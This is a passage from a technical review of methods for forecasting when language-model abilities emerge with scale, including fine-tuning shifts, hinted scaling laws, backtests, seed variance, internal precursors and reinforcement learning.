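A developer could use such forecasts to choose between two bodies of pretraining text without training a large model on each. Snell and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, two series of models trained on different text. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they measured the loss of both series on C4, a separate collection of web pages. They correctly forecast that V2 would reach the point of emergence on MMLU at a higher C4 loss than V1. The forecast was 2.311 nats for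 V2 and 2.254 for V1, and the actual values were 2.318 and 2.226.

This is a correct ranking of only one pair, and the actual gap, 0.09 nats, was smaller than the error allowed in a successful forecast. The two series also split text into tokens differently, which can change the average loss per token even if the models predict the text equally well. And emergence at a higher loss does not necessarily take less compute, since a model may need more compute to reach a given loss on one body of text than on another.

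The other trial was a forecast of emergence beyond any existing model in the series. The LLaMA 2 models almost always failed APPS, the harder programming benchmark, when they gave their single most likely answer. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of the problems, and the two smaller ones solved 0.04%. Fine-tuning on APPS problems shifted the point of emergence into the range of these models, as it had on the easier benchmarks. The law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss of 1.36, compared with the 70-billion-parameter model's loss of 1.5.

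Snell and colleagues converted this loss to a size of about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Bootstrapping gave a wider interval, 225 to 830 billion. The conversion relies on a three-constant curve that they fitted to four losses read off a published graph, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty in that curve. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so nobody can check the forecast. The experiment shows that the shift also occurs on a harder task and in larger models.

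### Why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect, but they narrowed down the possible explanations with experiments on MMLU. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely changed the loss at which models began to improve. Prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial inputs placed before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, didn't shift that point either, although it raised the scores of models already past it.

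By contrast, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the model's parameters can change, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning. This was true even at rank 1, the most restricted form, where the change to each table of parameters has to be the product of one column of numbers and one row.

Changing the parameters therefore seems to matter, though the change can be very simple. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has. However, Snell and colleagues leave open the possibility that fine-tuning instead speeds up a change that pretraining would have produced later. They also note that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might have a larger effect.

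In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and this also moved the point of emergence on MMLU. The models probably learned more about handling lettered options than about MMLU's 57 subjects. Performance improved more smoothly with scale when the models were scored on the likelihood of each answer's text, without a list of lettered options. So part of the jump on MMLU seems to come from learning the format. This can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the model writes its answer freely.

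### Few-shot ability and ability after training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models from many developers, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Among the models trained before November 2023, MMLU scores began to rise at about $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 17 times less. A linear fit of scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the apparent emergence, even though the metric was still accuracy.

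Changing the metric did not have this effect. MMLU performance measured by the Brier score still improved sharply between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' check using a probability-based metric.

The comparison between older and newer models matters more for forecasting. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data, the difference was small and not statistically significant. They attribute the original gap to developers having started to include more task-like material in pretraining, such as instructions and answers to questions.

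If so, the few-shot point of emergence depends partly on what the developer puts in the pretraining text. An emergence law fitted to a small model forecasts emergence in larger models trained on a similar mixture. If the developer then adds many exam questions, the ability will probably appear sooner than forecast, even if the law was accurate for the original mixture.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same sufficiently large set of task data and studying how scores grow with compute. This makes forecasting easier because more of the small models score above the floor and forecasters don't have to extrapolate back to a handful of prompt examples. But the method forecasts how well a model could do the task after fine-tuning, not whether a general-purpose model will do it from a prompt. For a dangerous capability, the score after fine-tuning may be more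 useful, since someone could fine-tune a model to do harm.

Both approaches need suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result a lot. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. They also note that many benchmarks have no training set, and that MMLU's official one is largely reading comprehension, although the test is mostly about general knowledge. Snell and colleagues avoided that mismatch by fine-tuning on MMLU's test questions and scoring the models on its separate validation questions. A forecaster studying a new capability may not have extra questions to train on.

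### Forecasts for coding agents

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for coding agents, which have to combine many skills over a long series of steps. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, applies the emergence law to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models have to fix real problems in software projects. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted law explained 95% of the variation in the Llama results and 99% in the Qwen results.

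These figures show that the curve closely fits the two fine-tuned models. The abstract suggests that the law could predict how larger models will behave, but it doesn't report a larger model's score to check this. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than the OpenLLaMA test, which could have shown the forecasts to be wrong.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) predicted which pretrained models would become good coding agents after further training, then checked their predictions against later results. Pretrained models almost always fail SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, because they can't yet operate the tools. So the researchers took successful attempts by much stronger models and found the first edit in each that made the project pass its tests. They replayed each attempt up to just before that edit and gave the weaker model up to 16 tries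 to continue from there.

For ten models, the ranking on this test had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the ranking after full training (1 is perfect agreement). HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.39 with the later results. However, the method compares existing models and does not estimate the scale at which an ability will appear. It also requires a stronger model that can already do the task.

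### Using hints instead of fine-tuning

A newer method, from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), also makes a task easier and extrapolates back, but needs no fine-tuning. It gives models varying amounts of help. Two versions put part of a worked solution in the prompt, and a third combines a weak model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that is given the whole solution. The method then fits one curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, and uses it to forecast accuracy with no help.

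Removing the help gives exactly the original test. The emergence law doesn't reduce exactly to the original test, because it has to treat a few prompt examples as if they were fine-tuning data.

The third version also forecast much further ahead. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with $10^{23}$, and their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low. The gap in compute was a thousandfold, compared with about fourfold for Snell and colleagues' best results, though Snell and colleagues were predicting the position of a bend rather than a score.

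The hints require worked solutions, and the most accurate version also requires a suitable stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. The forecasts improved when van Adrichem and colleagues trained several copies of the small models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. Across nine sets of training models, the average error fell from 10.2 percentage points with only the original model at each level of compute to 3.3 with all available copies.

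## Backtests, meta-analysis and repeated training runs

PassUntil forecast the performance of a model with about 2.5 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, and the emergence law's forecasts reached at most about four times. A developer planning a much larger model needs to know how quickly such forecasts get worse as they extend further. A backtest can measure this by forecasting an existing model from only smaller or earlier ones, then repeating the forecast with more and more of the expensive models left out.

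### How far ahead a fitted curve holds

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues ran this kind of test on Pythia, a public series of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The target was the largest model after 300 billion tokens of training. They sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and estimated pass@k for values of $k$ up to 10,000. Their curve was OpenAI's with a constant added:

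$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $E_0$, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each $k$.

For 1 or 100 attempts per problem on GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. With closer models in the fit, the error for 1 or 100 attempts leveled off at about 10%. That is an error in the logarithm, so its effect on the pass rate depends on how rare success is:

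| True pass rate | Forecast if −log is 10% too high | Forecast if −log is 10% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 54% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 0.63% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.025% |

The forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6 when the true success rate is 1%, and by a factor of 2.5 when it is 0.01%. This is still accurate enough for a developer to distinguish a model that will succeed once in a hundred attempts from one that will succeed once in ten thousand.

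Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also fitted a scaling law that predicts pass rates from the likelihood a model assigns to reference solutions. On GSM8K, the law's constants barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, the exponent was stable over a compute range of only about 100-fold. The constants were steadier than those of the compute-based law, but the forecasts were no more accurate. The law also requires the target model's likelihood, which forecasters must predict if they have not trained that model.

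The added constant conflicts with the task scaling law's assumption that a good enough model would always succeed. For single attempts on GSM8K, the fitted $E_0$ was about 2, which would cap the success rate at about 14% no matter how much compute the developer used. Models from other families score well above that, so the cap probably comes from the Pythia series or the fit. But a law without the constant would probably have been too optimistic here.

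These results come from one model family. Guessing may inflate the weakest models' scores, since GSM8K answers are whole numbers, often small, and a model with 10,000 attempts will get some right by luck. Because the experiment involved no fine-tuning, it doesn't test the emergence law.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a similar power law, without the constant, on models they trained at Apple. They fitted it to runs of between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The relative error in accuracy was 5.1% on HumanEval, 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, another programming benchmark. The relative error is much larger on LBPP than on HumanEval mainly because LBPP scores are lower. In absolute terms, the two errors were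 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

A more flexible curve with a bend halved the error on LBPP but raised it to 13.9% on GSM8K, and a forecaster would have had to choose between the curves in advance. More importantly for emergence, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. Their forecasts therefore start from models that already performed better than chance.

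### How common are regular trends?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. When plotted against a simple transformation of the loss on held-out text, scores closely followed a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

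Small changes in setup could also change the trend. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

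The 39% is the share of tasks that a straight line fits, so it doesn't measure how often either forecasting method succeeds. A task on which scores stay flat and then jump counts as a failure, although both methods were designed for that case. Lourie and colleagues also did not sample thousands of answers or fine-tune the models, so some of the irregular tasks might look regular under PassUntil or become predictable with the emergence law.

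The sensitivity to setup is more directly relevant because Snell and colleagues measured loss on C4 when they ranked the two OpenLLaMA training mixtures, and the CoQA example suggests that using different text could have changed the ranking. Both methods would also fail if scores fell with scale, since neither formula allows a better model to score lower.

Poor tuning of small models may cause some of these problems. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws for pretraining loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each scale, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning can make small models look comparatively weak and progress with scale look too steep. This matters more for PassUntil, whose smallest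 models had about 30 million parameters, than for the emergence law, which Snell and colleagues fitted to models with 3 billion or more.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

The emergence law assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of relationship with more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, including MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

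Changing the pretraining text shifted the relationship substantially. Even removing duplicates from a text collection moved it slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and the tokenizer made little. Neither did the architecture, even when they replaced the transformer, the usual design for language models, with a very different one called Mamba. (They measured loss per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable and would have removed one of the doubts about the OpenLLaMA comparison.)

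This supports using a small model's checkpoints to forecast a larger model trained on the same text, but not a model from another family with different training data.

Even with the data fixed, the result is about loss on the answers, not accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, one series of Mamba models never beat chance, but its loss on the correct answers followed the usual curve. A good forecast of that loss would not show at what point the ability emerges, as Wei and colleagues had found on BIG-bench.

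### When identical runs turn out differently

A model's parameters start at random values, and its training text usually arrives in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so a plot of score against size usually shows one seed per size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

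The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by loss instead of exact accuracy, so the split was not just an effect of the metric. They also found the split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, replaced the final attention layer and output layer of each with random values, and trained the copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. When it made up more than 20%, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 10% was enough for this.

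This was mostly a test of learning a format, and the copies shared nearly all of their original training. Still, the result is a problem for forecasts based on loss, because the copies' general training loss formed a single cluster while their MMLU results split. Equal loss on the same data may therefore imply similar ability on average without predicting what a particular run can do near the threshold.

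In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in models pretrained from scratch. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

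The change coincided with new patterns in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the change, that checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. However, they judged each ability by a single prompt, and a benchmark with many questions would probably show a more gradual change.

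If runs can split like this, a forecaster should predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run, as Zhao and colleagues argue. Suppose 30% of runs at a planned size learn a task and score 80%, while the others score zero. The average is 24%, a score that no single run will get.

Neither PassUntil nor the emergence law estimates the chance that a training run produces a model that can answer at all. PassUntil estimates how often one trained model answers correctly, and the emergence law's intervals describe uncertainty about a curve fitted to one model series. More samples or fine-tuning subsets would not help, because estimating that chance requires training runs that nobody has done. In the invented example, there is about a 12% chance that all six separate runs would fail, which would make the task look impossible at that size. A forecaster could train many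 copies of the small models, measure how the chance of success grows with size and extrapolate, but this would take much more compute.

### Watching for signs inside a model

There may be a more direct warning for a run already in progress. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. The signal was the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known building block of induction. The time this head formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time induction appeared, and the median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

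All 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess of step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps. Howe's intervals were only about 300 steps wide and contained the actual step in all 15 held-out runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals also contained the actual step in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

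In a language designed to make the previous-token head useful for reasons other than induction, the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs that Howe had set up so that induction could not develop. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in the model's behavior. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time, so Howe expressed the warning time as a proportion of the time already elapsed instead of a fixed number of steps. The proportional rule held in five new runs.

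*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also predicts the timing of an ability from an internal precursor, with an error of 8.7%, compared with 42.5% for randomly chosen attention heads. Both approaches require someone to know which internal structure comes first. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and the experiments covered only induction in very small models.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

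Steps after pretraining now matter too. Many developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely, and let it write out long reasoning before it answers. There seems to be no published test of PassUntil or the emergence law with either reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

Pretraining loss may still help predict performance after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. The rank correlation between lower pretraining loss and a higher final score was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on how much compute went into reinforcement learning. They saw a similar pattern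 in checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. But they calculated the chess correlations on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and left out the hardest ones, which the models rarely solved and where an emergent ability would appear.

Very small success rates could matter a great deal here, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behavior that sometimes succeeds. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 85 million parameters to learn a rare action in an artificial puzzle world. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the researchers used the original model to calculate how many groups would contain at least one success with that action. About one run in ten learned the action when the expected number of such groups was about 10, about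 half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80. Almost every run learned the action for all nine puzzle rules or for none of them.

If the same threshold applied to an action that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, training in groups of 64 would need about 350,000 attempts for an even chance of learning it. The threshold is specific to that puzzle world and training recipe, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not yet test it on a large pretrained model. But it suggests that PassUntil could be used to estimate whether reinforcement learning would have enough successes to learn from, which Hu and colleagues did not try.

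The evidence for such predictions is weaker in ordinary language models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also have a higher pass@k afterwards.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares ways to predict which individual problems a new round of training will improve. For two base models, the best signal from the original model had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.16 with the actual gains. The gains of a checkpoint already trained further from the same base model were a better predictor, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28, but a forecaster would not have such a checkpoint for a new model.

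The pass@k backtests use more compute on a question only by making more attempts, so they also leave out the effect of longer reasoning. Longer reasoning changes the chance that each attempt succeeds, so a curve fitted to short answers could fail to predict an ability that appears only when the model reasons at length.
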